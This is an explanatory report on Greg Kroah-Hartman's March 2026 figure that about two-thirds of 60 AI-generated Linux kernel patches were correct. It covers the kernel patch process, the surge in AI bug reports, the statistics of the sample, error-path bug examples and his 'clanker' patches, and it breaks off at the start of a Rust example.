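# Greg Kroah-Hartman's March 2026 figures on AI-written Linux kernel patches

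## What Kroah-Hartman said, and where

In March 2026 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, told a journalist about an experiment he had run with AI. He typed one prompt, and the tool returned 60 problems with a fix for each. He said that about two-thirds of the fixes were right, and that about one-third were wrong but still pointed to a "relatively real problem".

The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system. It runs the hardware and shares it among programs. Developers change the kernel through patches, which are proposed changes to its source code. Each patch comes with a changelog, a description of what is wrong, why, and how the patch fixes it. Most parts of the kernel have a maintainer, a developer who decides which patches go into that part. The AI tools in question are large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and code and can read a program and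 write changes to it.

Kroah-Hartman made the remark in an interview that the technology news site The Register published on 26 March. The interviewer was Steven J. Vaughan-Nichols, according to Willison (2026), a programmer's weblog. This report quotes the remark from Slashdot's *Linux Maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman Says AI Tools Now Useful, Finding Real Bugs* (2026), a summary of 28 March that reproduces the passage about the patches. Kroah-Hartman publicly recommended the interview on the day it appeared, in reply to a social-media thread by hanno (2026), a writer on security flaws.

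The March figure, two-thirds of 60 patches, is Kroah-Hartman's spoken recollection of a private trial, which limits what the sample can show. There is no known dataset or paper behind it, no list of the patches, and no text of the prompt, which Kroah-Hartman called "really stupid". The figure was also something of an aside, as most of what Slashdot excerpts is about bug reports and about AI as a reviewer of other people's patches, which Kroah-Hartman described as its main use in the kernel so far. The sentence right after the figure says that the working patches still needed human cleanup, better changelogs and integration work. This qualification is missing from many retellings. It is outside the quotation marks, so it is Vaughan-Nichols's paraphrase.

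### Kroah-Hartman's place in the project

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation, employs Kroah-Hartman as a Fellow. He gave a keynote, *LLMs and the kernel security process* (Kroah-Hartman, 2026), at a 2026 networking conference. According to his speaker's biography for the conference, he is responsible for the kernel's stable releases, which are corrected versions of kernels already in use. He also belongs to the kernel's security team and to the group that assigns CVE numbers, the public identifiers for security flaws. He maintains the code for USB, terminals (TTY) and the driver core, the shared code that device drivers use.

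Kroah-Hartman came to kernel development from embedded systems. In a podcast from OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, he recalled writing firmware for printers, barcode scanners and the machines that dispense drugs in hospitals. About 25 years ago, he wrote his first kernel driver over a free weekend. Other developers immediately replied with a list of its faults; he had not known that code might have to run on two processors at once. In 2005, which he calls the year the project grew up, the kernel gained its security team and its present system of stable releases.

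The best reason to take Kroah-Hartman's verdict on a small fix seriously is his work on the stable trees, much of which involves telling sound small fixes from unsound ones. His June 2026 slides, *Linux in the Land of LLMs*, report that the kernel accepted 78,209 changes from 5,221 developers in 2025, with about 50 changes a day going into the stable trees. At that rate, sixty patches are a little more than one day's intake. The rules for stable patches are strict on paper. *Everything you ever wanted to know about Linux -stable releases*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, requires a patch to be "obviously correct and tested", to fit within 100 lines including the surrounding context, and to fix only one thing, which must be a real bug that bothers people.

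He also has little record of enthusiasm for AI companies. In the same slides, he advises organisations to ignore "doom marketing", to run open models on their own machines and not to wait for the next model. He calls security reports and fixes from LLMs "real", so he still had a good opinion of the tools after March.

### How a patch reaches the kernel

Only Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, can merge patches into the mainline, the official version of the kernel. Almost all selection happens before patches reach him. The route is roughly as follows, according to two guides in the Linux kernel documentation, *How the development process works* and *Posting patches*.

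The author prepares the patch against a particular version of the kernel, tests it as far as possible and writes the changelog. Each patch should contain one logical change, and the kernel must still build and run after it is applied. The author adds a "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies the right to submit the code, and sends everything as plain-text e-mail to the relevant maintainer and a public mailing list.

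Developers on the list reply with questions and objections, and the author revises the patch and sends it again. This can be quick for a minor fix, but it can take years for a large or disputed change. Once satisfied, the maintainer adds the patch to their tree, a separate copy of the kernel source that holds changes waiting for the next release. The patch also goes into linux-next, a trial combination of all such trees, where developers can see whether one person's change breaks another's.

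Every two or three months, Torvalds opens a "merge window" of about two weeks and pulls in what the maintainers have collected. For the next six to ten weeks he takes little except fixes, and then he releases the new kernel. The stable team (Kroah-Hartman) then adds important fixes to kernels people already run, but only after those fixes are in the mainline.

Torvalds looks closely at some of the patches he pulls and takes the rest on trust. In version 2.6.38, an old release that the documentation uses as its example, he picked 112 of more than 9,500 patches himself. The maintainer's opinion therefore usually decides whether a patch gets in. Kroah-Hartman is giving that kind of opinion when he calls a patch right, although another maintainer would decide on code outside his own areas. He was also judging the patches at the start of the process, fresh from the tool. In the quoted passage,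 he does not mention how many of the 60 he later posted to a list.

Security bugs are reported more privately. According to *Security bugs* in the Linux kernel documentation, the finder should write to the maintainers of the affected code and copy the security team, a closed list of developers who check the report and help with the fix. A report has to name the affected versions, describe the problem and include a reproducer, meaning a way to trigger the bug on demand. A proposed fix is optional but very welcome, even if it turns out to be wrong, because it helps the maintainers understand the bug. Kroah-Hartman similarly told OpenSSF that he would rather get a broken patch than none, since it at least shows where to look. A wrong patch for a real bug is still useful to someone who handles security reports, which probably explains his mild tone about the third that failed.

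### From invented reports to real ones

In 2025, a year earlier, he joked on social media, posting as gregkh, that it had been zero days since the security team last received an AI-hallucinated "security report", in the style of a factory accident board. LWN, a news site that covers kernel development, quoted the post in its *Quote of the week* (2025). He said the team received about one such report a week, which he thought was not bad compared with other projects. He noted one exception, in which people had recently used an AI tool to find a real security bug, but they had checked that it was real before reporting it and had sent a patch.

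By the time of the Register interview, good AI reports had become normal. "Something happened a month ago, and the world switched," Kroah-Hartman said, which puts the change in about February 2026. He said earlier AI reports had been obviously wrong or poor, and the team had found them rather funny. Now the reports were good, and the security teams of other open-source projects, who talk to one another informally, were all seeing the same change. He could not explain it, but supposed there must have been "some inflection point somewhere with the tools".

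Other people's observations support Kroah-Hartman's account of the change but date it less precisely, and it seems to have happened over one winter rather than in a particular week. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, lead developer of the traffic-balancing software HAProxy and a longtime kernel developer. Tarreau remembered the kernel's security list getting two or three reports a week two years before, then perhaps ten a week over the past year, with AI slop accounting for the whole increase. Since the start of 2026 the list had been getting five to ten a day, most of them correct, and the team had brought in more maintainers to cope. Tarreau's recollection doesn't quite match Kroah-Hartman's figure of one invented report a week in 2025, but both men were estimating, and Kroah-Hartman's post describes a single moment in that year. In the replies to hanno's thread, a developer of systemd,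 the software that starts and supervises services on many Linux machines, dated the jump in quality to late 2025. Kroah-Hartman himself told OpenSSF it happened "about a month or two ago" and, a moment later, said two months.

It is harder to tell whether the tools improved or more people started using them. Hanno, who admits to a bias towards stories of AI failing, at first attributed the early successes to money, reasoning that a well-funded team of experts can find flaws in any large program. That explanation became less convincing as reports arrived everywhere at once. Another participant in the thread wondered whether the flood of reports would continue if users had to pay the real cost of running the models. Tarreau's account suggests wider use. Every day, the security list was now receiving duplicates, in which two people reported the same bug, possibly using slightly different tools.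 This had never happened before. More users alone would not make wrong reports correct, however, so probably both things happened.

It is also safest to read "real" in Kroah-Hartman's claim narrowly, as meaning that the reports described actual faults in the code, whether or not they were security flaws. The systemd developer complained that LLMs do not grasp a security model of any complexity, so they often report bugs that endanger nobody as security flaws. Hanno answered that people have the same trouble, and that developers still argue over what counts as a vulnerability.

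By May, the problem was the number of reports. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* quotes Torvalds that month calling the security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because so many people were finding the same things with the same tools. Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use* summarises new kernel documentation by Tarreau, under which reporters should treat any bug they find with AI as already public, and propose and test a fix where they can.

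### The interview with theCUBE

Kroah-Hartman also gave an interview that week at KubeCon + CloudNativeCon Europe, a cloud software conference in Amsterdam. He spoke to Rob Strechay and Paul Nashawaty of theCUBE (2026), a video programme that has published a transcript. He described the shift in nearly the same words as he did to Vaughan-Nichols, saying that the kernel team used to get obvious slop and then "something switched a month ago and I don't know what". Because different interviewers recorded the two accounts, there is little doubt that The Register reported him accurately on this point. Both accounts are still his own testimony, and the outside support for it comes from people like Tarreau.

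The setting was friendly to AI companies. Kroah-Hartman appeared beside Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of OpenSSF, who was there to discuss a new security programme backed by Anthropic, Amazon's AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. SiliconANGLE's *AI-generated bug reports are turning into a nightmare for open-source maintainers* (2026), the write-up from theCUBE's parent company, discloses that the Cloud Native Computing Foundation sponsored the segment but had no editorial control over it.

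Even so, he played down the bugs there, calling them "low hanging fruit", easy and tiny. He described the method as pattern matching, which means taking a bug that somebody has already fixed and looking for the same mistake elsewhere in the code. He put the 500 bugs that Anthropic had announced in open-source software in this class, and he compared the new tools with static analysis, the older practice of having a program inspect source code without running it. Part of the change was that many more people were running such tools. Robinson added, and Kroah-Hartman agreed, that a model is trained on a snapshot of the code, so some of the bugs in Anthropic's batch had already been fixed when the reports came in.

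Kroah-Hartman was not worried about the kernel, which has enough maintainers to share the work. He was more concerned about smaller projects, and hoped the new money would buy them tools to manage the load. He gave theCUBE no figures on patches. The count of 60 patches comes from the Register interview. A success rate of about two-thirds also appears in the OpenSSF podcast, but there he was talking about patches he had a local model write for security bugs other people had reported.

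## How the 60 patches were counted

Each of the 60 items in the March figure paired a problem that the tool reported in the code with a patch to fix it. Slashdot quotes Kroah-Hartman as giving the tool's answer as "Here's 60 problems I found, and here's the fixes for them." PC Gamer's *Linux kernel maintainer says AI has suddenly become useful for devs* prints the same sentence, but both outlets took it from The Register, so the count still has only one source.

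A pair can fail because its finding describes no real problem, or because its patch does harm or does not properly fix a real problem. The experiment therefore tested bug-finding and repair together. The patches Kroah-Hartman discussed in the OpenSSF podcast tested only repair, because people had already reported those bugs.

His statement contains two success rates, one for the patches and a much higher one for the findings behind them. About 40 of the 60 patches were right, or 67%. Even the wrong third pointed to "relatively real" problems, and the other 40 findings must have been real too, since a patch can hardly be right if nothing was broken. Taken literally, this means all 60 findings were at least relatively real. "Nearly all" is a safer reading, because he was speaking loosely and did not explain "relatively". If half of the 20 doubtful findings turned out to describe nothing, the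 rate would be 50 of 60, or 83%. He was calling the patches wrong, so it is a mistake to say that one finding in three was a false alarm.

Kroah-Hartman did not mention reproducing any of the bugs, so "relatively real" may simply be his opinion as an experienced reader of kernel code. An AI tool can describe a bug convincingly without ever triggering it. *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (2026) describes this problem with AI programs that review kernel patches. They post comments asserting that a patch contains a bug, but someone still has to produce the evidence, which leaves maintainers with many unverified alerts. The paper's own system, ReproCue, writes a reproducer for the reported crash and runs it.

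The pairs may also not match patches as kernel developers count them. In *Security Fix Dynamics*, a statistical study of the kernel's change history, Beale (2026) estimates that 39% of the kernel's security fixes belong to a series, a set of linked patches that developers submit together. The estimate is rough because Beale had to infer each series from the timing of the changes, but some of the 60 problems could have needed more than one patch. Several problems could also have needed only one patch between them, because a tool can report the same mistake copied into ten drivers as ten problems with ten fixes.

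### What Kroah-Hartman has not published

Several basic facts about the experiment are not known to be public:

- Which model he used. Models differ a great deal at this work, even when one company releases them a few months apart.
- The prompt, including whether it asked for a certain number of problems. If a limit stopped the tool at 60, these may have been the most obvious ones.
- Which code the tool searched, and how much of it. A neglected driver and the heavily reviewed core of the kernel need not give the same results.
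- The list of patches, without which nobody can recount them or look for duplicates.
- The test he applied. He may have read the patches, compiled them or run the patched kernel, and each of these catches different faults.
- Whether anyone else checked his verdicts.

No known later account by Kroah-Hartman fills these gaps. The June slides from his London talk contain a sample prompt but nothing about the 60 patches. The published description of his July keynote is about the flood of security reports reaching the networking developers.

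Kroah-Hartman's August slides come closest to showing what he ran in March, because they include two complete commands. One gives the model the prompt "Fix this code", which fits his description of a "really stupid" prompt, but he does not connect it with the March experiment. The other has the model play in a CTF ("capture the flag", a hacking contest) and write up the most serious vulnerability it can find, which would normally produce one finding per run, not 60. He lists several programs for running models but does not identify the model behind the March figure.

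The same slides summarise a case study by an unnamed "someone", who analysed 200 targets in three days for $10,000 and ended up with 108 verified critical findings. The summary gives little detail, but Kroah-Hartman has disclosed even less about his own count.

A batch of patches from April is easy to mistake for the missing list. It's FOSS's *Is a Clanker Being Used to Carry Out AI Fuzzing* reports that Kroah-Hartman posted three fixes for the kernel's SMB code, which shares files over a network, after running new tools on it. ("Clanker", a mocking word for a robot, was his name for the branch that held the work.) He chose that code because he could easily test it on virtual machines. More patches followed for USB, Wi-Fi and other areas. The code and patches for this batch are public, as is some information about the testing. Slashdot's *Greg Kroah-Hartman Tests New 'Clanker T1000' Fuzzing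 Tool for Linux Patches* quotes him as saying that the patches passed "my very limited testing" and that reviewers should not trust them at all.

The model behind the April patches is also unknown. In their Assisted-by tag, which names the tool that helped make a patch, Kroah-Hartman entered "gregkh_clanker_t1000", apparently a joke about the *Terminator* films. It's FOSS thought he was writing the fixes himself and using the tool only to find bugs. If so, the April work was different in kind from the March experiment. Some of the 60 patches may have ended up in the April branch, but no public source connects the two.

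### How far chance could move the figure

Sixty is a small sample. Suppose the tool had a fixed chance of writing a right patch, and each of the 60 was an independent try. Another 60 tries would probably not give exactly 40 successes again. A confidence interval shows which underlying rates fit the observed result reasonably well. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

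where p is the observed share, n is the number of tries and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 40/60 and n = 60, the centre is 65.7% and the margin is 11.6 percentage points either way, so the interval runs from about 54% to 77%. If someone repeated the whole exercise many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

From the data, it is fairly safe to say that the tool got more than half of its patches right under the conditions of that trial, but the data don't show whether its success rate is closer to 60% or 75%.

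The interval covers only chance variation, not other sources of error such as rounding. Kroah-Hartman said "about one-third", and he might have said the same if 37 or 43 patches had been right. The interval for 37 runs from 49% to 73%, and for 43 from 59% to 81%. Allowing for rounding alone widens the plausible range to roughly 49–81%.

A bigger worry is that the formula treats the 60 patches as independent, when some may fix similar bugs. A tool will tend to get every instance of the same kind of mistake right or every instance wrong. Kroah-Hartman gave a reason to expect such repetition when he told another participant in hanno's thread that the tools were just doing "fuzzy pattern matching". Nobody outside the experiment knows how much repetition there was. If, for example, the patches fell into 15 groups of four near-copies, and each group succeeded or failed together, there would be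 only 15 independent results, with 10 successes, and the interval would run from 42% to 85%.

A formula also can't account for the trial having only one prompt, presumably one model, and one judge. Kroah-Hartman is very well qualified to judge the patches, but he knew that a machine had written them all, and knowing this can affect people's opinions. Iannone and Camporese (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked people to choose between two security patches without telling them that AI models had written both. They then told the participants that a human had written one of the two, and let them reconsider. Most ignored the information, but there were signs that people tended to switch to the supposedly human patch. An effect like this would have made Kroah-Hartman too strict. He also seems to have been pleasantly surprised by the results, which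 could have made him too lenient. A second reviewer who didn't know the patches' source would have been a useful check.

### Requested patches and submitted patches

The larger danger is applying the figure to patches it didn't cover. AI Beat's *Something Happened a Month Ago*, a short blog summary, says AI-generated kernel patches went overnight from garbage to about two-thirds correct. This combines two separate remarks. Kroah-Hartman described a sudden change in the security reports that other people sent to the kernel team. The two-thirds figure was for patches he had requested himself, and he counted everything the tool returned.

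Maintainers receive only the patches that someone has chosen to submit. Someone who ran Kroah-Hartman's prompt on the same code and submitted everything the tool returned could expect a success rate close to his, allowing for chance. Someone who tested the patches first, discarded the failures and repaired the rest would have a higher success rate.

*We Must Have Missed This Comment* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it can matter that people select and edit patches before sending them. It describes ReCite, a tool that finds comments in the kernel's code that mention functions which no longer exist, then uses an LLM to draft corrections. The researchers checked 200 drafts by hand and found that 85 (42.5%) were usable as they stood and another 93 needed minor changes. They sent 75 patches to the kernel developers, who had accepted 50 by the time the paper came out. That two-thirds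 acceptance rate, which matches the March figure by coincidence, is much higher than the 42.5% for raw drafts. The comparison needs some caution, since a maintainer's acceptance is a different test from the researchers' own, and a comment is easier to correct than working code. But the gap is in the direction one would expect when people choose what to send and can improve it first.

Submitted patches can also be worse because the sender may have used a weaker model or may not understand the code well enough to notice a bad fix, and some people have reasons to send as much as possible. AI Beat's *Something happened a month ago, and the world switched* (2026), a longer post on the same blog, gives the example of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data. Its lead developer stopped paying rewards for bug reports because fewer than 5% of the AI-generated ones were valid. Those were reports,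 not patches, but a patch for a nonexistent bug is also useless. Someone who replied to Kroah-Hartman's August announcement about AI patches suspected that many senders only wanted a kernel contribution for their CVs.

In that announcement he refused nearly all LLM patches for staging, the kernel directory that holds substandard drivers and where new developers train. Linux Pro Magazine's *The Linux Kernel Dev Staging Area Now Rejects AI-Generated Patches* explains that he still accepts security fixes that the sender has tested on the actual hardware. He made the rule partly because beginners learn nothing when a model does their exercises, so it is not only about quality. The reviewer in Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* complained more directly about quality, saying that AI slop patches were already wasting too much time.

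A project can turn down a correct change because nobody explained it properly or because it would be hard to maintain, so acceptance rates from other projects do not show how many AI-written patches are correct. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) cites large studies of open-source software in which projects accepted fewer changes from AI agents than from people. Reviewers merged routine edits quickly and were more sceptical of security changes.

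The kernel has no reliable total of AI patches from which to calculate a rate. From January 2026 its guidance asked contributors to declare AI help with the Assisted-by tag. Developers removed the references to the tag in October, after maintainers concluded that it gave no reliable signal. According to Beale, the change that removed them recorded the tag on about 10% of commits (accepted changes) in the latest development cycle, "while actual LLM use is far more widespread". The tag is also ambiguous, since it can mean that AI found the bug, wrote the patch or only reviewed it. And a count of accepted changes leaves out the patches that maintainers rejected, which would be needed too.

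The people sending patches have also changed since March. Beale counted fixes to code more than 180 days old and found that first-time contributors wrote 258 of them in the last quarter of 2025 and 3,149 in the third quarter of 2026. About a third of the later group declared AI help. Even a perfectly measured success rate from March might not apply to the patches these newcomers send.

### What the tool missed

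Both rates in the March figure concern precision, the share of a tool's findings that are real. Neither measures recall, the share of the real bugs in the code that the tool finds. Calculating recall requires knowing how many real bugs the code contained.

If the code that Kroah-Hartman searched contained 60 bugs and the tool found them all, recall would be 100%. If the code contained 600 bugs, recall would be 10%, and with 6,000 it would be 1%. He could have made the same statement in each case. A cautious tool that reports only the most obvious mistakes can have excellent precision and still miss nearly all the bugs.

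Researchers can partly measure a tool's recall by testing it on known bugs, though this leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet. AI Beat describes such a test of Sashiko, an AI patch reviewer built by the Google engineer Roman Gushchin and now hosted by the Linux Foundation. Sashiko detected 53.6% of 1,000 kernel bugs that developers had since fixed, a respectable result given that human reviewers had let all of them through. A limited manual check put its false positives below 20%. If that means the share of its findings that were false, its precision was above 80%.

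The 60 findings were certainly a tiny part of the bugs in the whole kernel. Beale counted 13,562 fixes from April to September 2026 to code that was more than 180 days old when it was fixed, so almost all of that code already existed when Kroah-Hartman spoke. Sixty is less than half a percent of that number, and developers were still finding more bugs. He presumably searched only a small part of the kernel, though, and the tool could have found a large or small share of the bugs in that part.

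This limits what a maintainer can do with such a tool. In the comments under Slashdot's summary, the reader gweihir argued that whether someone still has to do a full review depends on the bugs the tool missed, and that a full review isn't much faster when there are fewer bugs left to find. Forty correct patches are useful either way, but they don't justify ending review of the code they came from.

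## What kinds of bugs the patches fixed

In March, Kroah-Hartman described the bugs that AI could handle only as "simple little error conditions, properly detecting error conditions". The phrase covers code that doesn't detect when an operation fails, and perhaps also code that detects the failure but cleans up badly. He did not sort the 60 problems by type, so some may have been of another kind.

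An error path is the code that runs when an operation fails. It typically frees the memory that the function has already allocated, then reports the failure to the caller.

### Why error paths go wrong

Most of the kernel is written in C, where a function usually reports failure through the number it returns, which the caller can ignore. C also leaves cleanup to the programmer. A driver's setup function may need memory, an interrupt, a clock signal and several registrations with other parts of the kernel, one after the other. If the fifth step fails, the function has to undo the first four, normally in reverse order. Each step therefore needs its own error exit to undo the earlier steps, and a developer who later adds a step in the middle has to correct every exit after it. Drivers are the largest part of the kernel's source, and developers often base a new driver on an existing one, copying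 its mistakes too.

Ordinary testing rarely reaches this code. A request for a few kilobytes of memory almost never fails on a healthy machine, and a registration may fail only when two devices claim the same name. The kernel's fault-injection facility can make such calls fail on purpose, but most drivers won't run far enough to reach them without the right hardware, which few testers own.

These bugs can therefore survive for a long time. Slashdot's *Rust Will Save Linux From AI, Says Greg Kroah-Hartman* reports two examples from a talk Kroah-Hartman gave in May 2026. One was a 15-year-old Bluetooth bug in which the code used a pointer without checking it. The other was in the code for Xen, a system for running virtual machines, where, he said, "we forgot to unlock" in an error path. He said most kernel bugs were "this tiny, minor stuff".

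A program that reads source code can find such bugs more easily than a tester can. It doesn't need the hardware or have to trigger the failure, and one function often contains all the evidence, such as an unchecked return value or an early return that skips a cleanup. The program can also compare the code with thousands of correct versions of the same few lines elsewhere in the kernel.

### One bug, two patches

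The following invented driver has a bug of this kind. Its setup function, which kernel developers call a probe function, allocates two pieces of memory and then registers a device file that programs can use to access the hardware.

```c
static int demo_probe(struct platform_device *pdev)
{
	struct demo *d;

	d = devm_kzalloc(&pdev->dev, sizeof(*d), GFP_KERNEL);
	if (!d)
		return -ENOMEM;

	d->buf = kmalloc(4096, GFP_KERNEL);
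	if (!d->buf)
		return -ENOMEM;

	/* ... fill in d->misc ... */
	misc_register(&d->misc);	/* result ignored */
	return 0;
}
```

If `misc_register()` fails, the function still returns 0, which means success. The kernel then treats the device as working although no program can open it, and the 4,096-byte buffer goes unused. When someone later removes the driver, its cleanup code tries to unregister a device that was never registered.

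A right patch checks the result, frees the buffer and passes the error on:

```diff
+	int err;
 ...
-	misc_register(&d->misc);
+	err = misc_register(&d->misc);
+	if (err) {
+		kfree(d->buf);
+		return err;
+	}
 	return 0;
```

The `kfree()` line is necessary because the kernel does not run a driver's removal function after a failed setup. A patch that only returned the error would leak the buffer.

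Now suppose that the tool finds the same bug but writes this instead:

```diff
+	if (err) {
+		kfree(d->buf);
+		kfree(d);
+		return err;
+	}
```

This looks more thorough, since the function allocated both `buf` and `d`. But `d` came from `devm_kzalloc()`, and the prefix `devm_` means that the kernel ties the memory to the device and frees it automatically when setup fails. With the extra line, the driver frees the memory and then the kernel frees it again. By that time another part of the kernel may be using it, and the second free can corrupt that part's data. (The kernel also keeps a small record in front of such memory, so `d` does not point to the start of the block, and passing it to `kfree()` is an error in itself.)

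The finding is real in both cases, because the driver did ignore a failure. The second patch is wrong because it turns a small fault into memory corruption. It compiles, and it works on every machine where the registration succeeds, so a quick test would not reveal the error. To catch it, the maintainer has to notice five letters in an earlier line, or in another file if the driver allocates its memory there. Some of the 20 patches that Kroah-Hartman called wrong may have failed like this, but he described none of them.

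Real interfaces are easy to misuse in similar ways. If a call to `device_register()` fails, the driver must call `put_device()` instead of freeing the device structure directly. This gives up the driver's reference and lets the kernel free the structure once no other references remain. The mailing-list archive LKML (2026) has April threads on two patches titled "fix reference leak on failed device registration", one in code for Arm performance counters and the other for an unrelated chip, the SM501.

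The opposite mistake is freeing something that the code never allocated. King, in *ksmbd*, fixed a function in the kernel's SMB file server that could free a pointer that had never been set. The function called a decoder, which set the pointer to a harmless empty value on every kind of failure except one. Coverity, a commercial static analyser, had flagged the problem. Programs could find some of these bugs before LLMs existed, which fits Kroah-Hartman's comparison of the new tools with static analysis.

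### Bugs that depend on distant code

Other bugs are much harder to see because each line looks correct on its own. In a race, two pieces of code run at the same time and the result depends on their timing. The Linux kernel stable tree's *kernel/linux.git/drivers/usb/class, branch v6.1.176* (2026) includes a March fix for a race in a USB modem driver. The driver copied new data into a buffer and then updated the recorded length. That order is sensible, but compilers and processors may reorder such steps, so another piece of code could read the new length before the data had arrived and copy out uninitialised memory. Writing the fix required knowing the kernel's rules on memory ordering, which do not appear in that driver.

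Locking bugs can be spread over several files. The changelog for *Linux 7.1.4* (2026), a stable release from July, includes a fix for one in the timekeeping code. An earlier patch had moved the registration of a clock into another function. Registration takes a mutex, a lock that may put the caller to sleep while it waits. But the first caller of that function already held a spinlock, and code that holds this type of spinlock must never sleep. Neither piece of code was wrong on its own. The fix fetches the clock before taking the spinlock.

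A third group of hard bugs involves object lifetimes, where one part of the kernel frees an object that another part still uses. Adding a missing check doesn't help much with these bugs. The developer has to work out which code may still be using the object, and often has to change when the code takes or releases a reference.

The XFS file system fixes in the same release show the difference. In at least eleven of them, XFS developer Darrick J. Wong credits an AI tool called LOLLM with "finding obvious bugs". These bugs include several off-by-one errors, a flag with its meaning reversed, and a missing step that had kept a set of consistency checks from ever running. Wong's batch also contains a locking fix with no AI tag. The code released a lock, took it again and kept using a map of the file's blocks that might have changed in between. The lack of a tag doesn't prove that Wong found this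 bug unaided.

By the summer, AI tools were also helping with harder bugs. In June, Chris Mason used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 to help fix a fault in FUSE, which lets ordinary programs provide file systems. If the kernel cancelled a piece of work at the wrong moment, the program waiting for it could hang for as long as the connection lasted. Mason explained in the changelog that a simpler fix would leave an empty entry on a list that another function reads without checking, which would crash the kernel. Seeing that problem requires reasoning about distant code, which a simple error check doesn't. The "simple little error conditions" that Kroah-Hartman trusted the tools with in March are therefore a poor guide to their limits a few months later.

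### The clanker patches

The closest public evidence of what Kroah-Hartman's own tools found is the series of "clanker" patches he posted in the spring, although no source links them to the 60.

Kroah-Hartman posted one of these patches in February, before the March interview. It fixed several HID drivers (the drivers for keyboards, mice and similar devices) and carried the tag "gkh_clanker_2000". Another developer had already added a check to one driver that could crash when somebody plugged in a broken device, and Kroah-Hartman added the same check to the remaining drivers that lacked it. He wrote that he had found the problem by running a tool to compare the code with a past kernel CVE. He described this pattern matching to theCUBE in the March interview.

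The main series began on 6 April with three patches for ksmbd, the kernel's SMB file server. Together they added nine lines and removed two. In the covering message, Kroah-Hartman (2026, *ksmbd*) called the problems "minor" and asked reviewers to "verify that I'm not just making this all up" before accepting anything.

One of the three is a real error-path bug similar to the invented example. When a client connects, it sends a block of login data, which the server decodes piece by piece. The server allocates memory for one piece, called the mechToken. If a later piece is malformed, decoding fails and the server sets a flag, `use_spnego`, to false. But the cleanup code freed the memory only if that flag was true, so this failure leaked it. Kroah-Hartman pointed out in the changelog that a client could trigger the leak without logging in, and so slowly use up the server's memory.

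The patch removes the flag from that condition, so the server now frees the token whenever there is one. Kroah-Hartman also made the server free the token when the connection closes, in case some other failure had skipped the cleanup. The second `kfree()` is safe here, unlike the one in the invented patch, because the existing code sets the pointer to `NULL` after freeing the memory, and `kfree(NULL)` does nothing.

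Another patch adds a missing bounds check. Windows-style file permissions identify each user or group by a SID, a series of numbers. One special SID carries Unix permissions in its third number. The server compared an incoming SID with the special one only up to the length of the shorter one, so a SID with just two numbers could match. The server then tried to read the missing third number. If the entry was at the very end of the data, Kroah-Hartman explained, the server read four bytes past the end and used part of them as the file's permissions. The patch makes the server check that the incoming SID has at least three numbers before comparing it with the special one.

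The remaining patch validates the length of a name that the client supplies. Namjae Jeon, who maintains ksmbd, accepted all three and thanked Kroah-Hartman for them. He did not mention any tests in his short reply.

Both of the bugs described in detail have since received CVE numbers. These alone are weak evidence that a bug is serious, because the kernel's CVE team assigns one to almost any fix that might affect security. NVD's *CVE-2026-31610 Detail*, in the US government's vulnerability database, covers the memory leak. OSV's *CVE-2026-31611* (2026), in a database of open-source flaws, covers the missing bounds check and rates its severity at 8.6 out of 10, which is hard to reconcile with "minor". The score reflects that an attacker could reach the bug over a network without a password, while Kroah-Hartman was probably thinking of how small the mistake was, or how few people run ksmbd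 servers for strangers to use.

The bounds-check patch was correct but missed a copy of the bug. The kernel's SMB client, which connects to other machines' file servers, lacked the same check in a function of the same name, so a malicious server could have attacked the client. About two weeks later, Bommarito fixed this in *smb* by adding one line.

Two more patches, from 20 April, fix data leaks in the driver for USB printers. A printer's reply to an identification request starts with two bytes that give the reply's length. A faulty or malicious printer could send only those two bytes, with the length set to 1,023. The driver relied on that number and could pass up to 1,021 bytes of old data from the kernel's heap (its general pool of memory) to whichever program had made the request. The second bug leaked a single byte in much the same way when the printer sent an empty reply to a status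 request.

For the status request, Kroah-Hartman cleared the buffer when the driver allocated it, so that a short reply could not expose anything secret. In the other patch, he cleared the buffer before each request. The usual fix would be to detect the short reply and report an error, but he rejected this for the status request. His changelog in the Linux kernel stable tree explains that many real printers send incorrect replies and would stop working. A model given only the code might well have added the error check. That would have been another wrong patch for a real bug, because it would have closed the leak but broken people's printers.

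Of these patches, only the mechToken fix repairs an error path in the strict sense. The others add or replace checks on data from outside the kernel. They still fit the second half of Kroah-Hartman's March phrase, about detecting error conditions, if malformed input counts as one.

The patches soon spread well beyond file sharing. Slashdot quotes the Linux news site Phoronix on a burst of patches within 48 hours that also touched LEDs, the flash-storage file system F2FS and LoongArch, a Chinese processor family. *Linux kernel's ‘second-in-command’ uses local AI bot to hunt bugs*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that close to two dozen had reached the mainline since 7 April. It also lists fixes to sound (ALSA), graphics (Nouveau, for Nvidia cards) and io_uring, an interface for fast input and output. Kroah-Hartman has not disclosed how many findings he threw away.

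All this ran on one small computer, a Framework Desktop with an AMD Ryzen AI Max+ chip. In this model, the processor and graphics unit can share up to 128 GB of memory, enough to run fairly large language models without a cloud service. Tom's Hardware describes the tool as a fuzzer, which feeds programs malformed input until something breaks. Kroah-Hartman mentioned "fuzzing tools" in his message about ksmbd, but the February patch came from comparing code, so the name "clanker" probably covers more than one method. Phoronix's *gkh_clanker_t1000 & gkh_clanker_2000 Continue Uncovering Linux Kernel Bugs* later reported that both tags were still in use, the second less often.

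He was just as wary of other people's patches of this type. In July a contributor sent three fixes for a USB driver. An LLM had looked for variants of a known bug and written the patches and changelogs, and the contributor had built the code and reviewed the results. Kroah-Hartman (2026) replied in *usbio*, "You can't rely on it being correct," and objected that the model had done all the work.

### The case for Rust

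In his May talk at RustWeek, a conference in Utrecht on the programming language Rust, Kroah-Hartman argued that the compiler should reject such mistakes before anyone has to review them. The kernel has included Rust code alongside C for several years, and its leading maintainers no longer consider this an experiment.

In Rust, the main steps of the invented driver might look like this:

```rust
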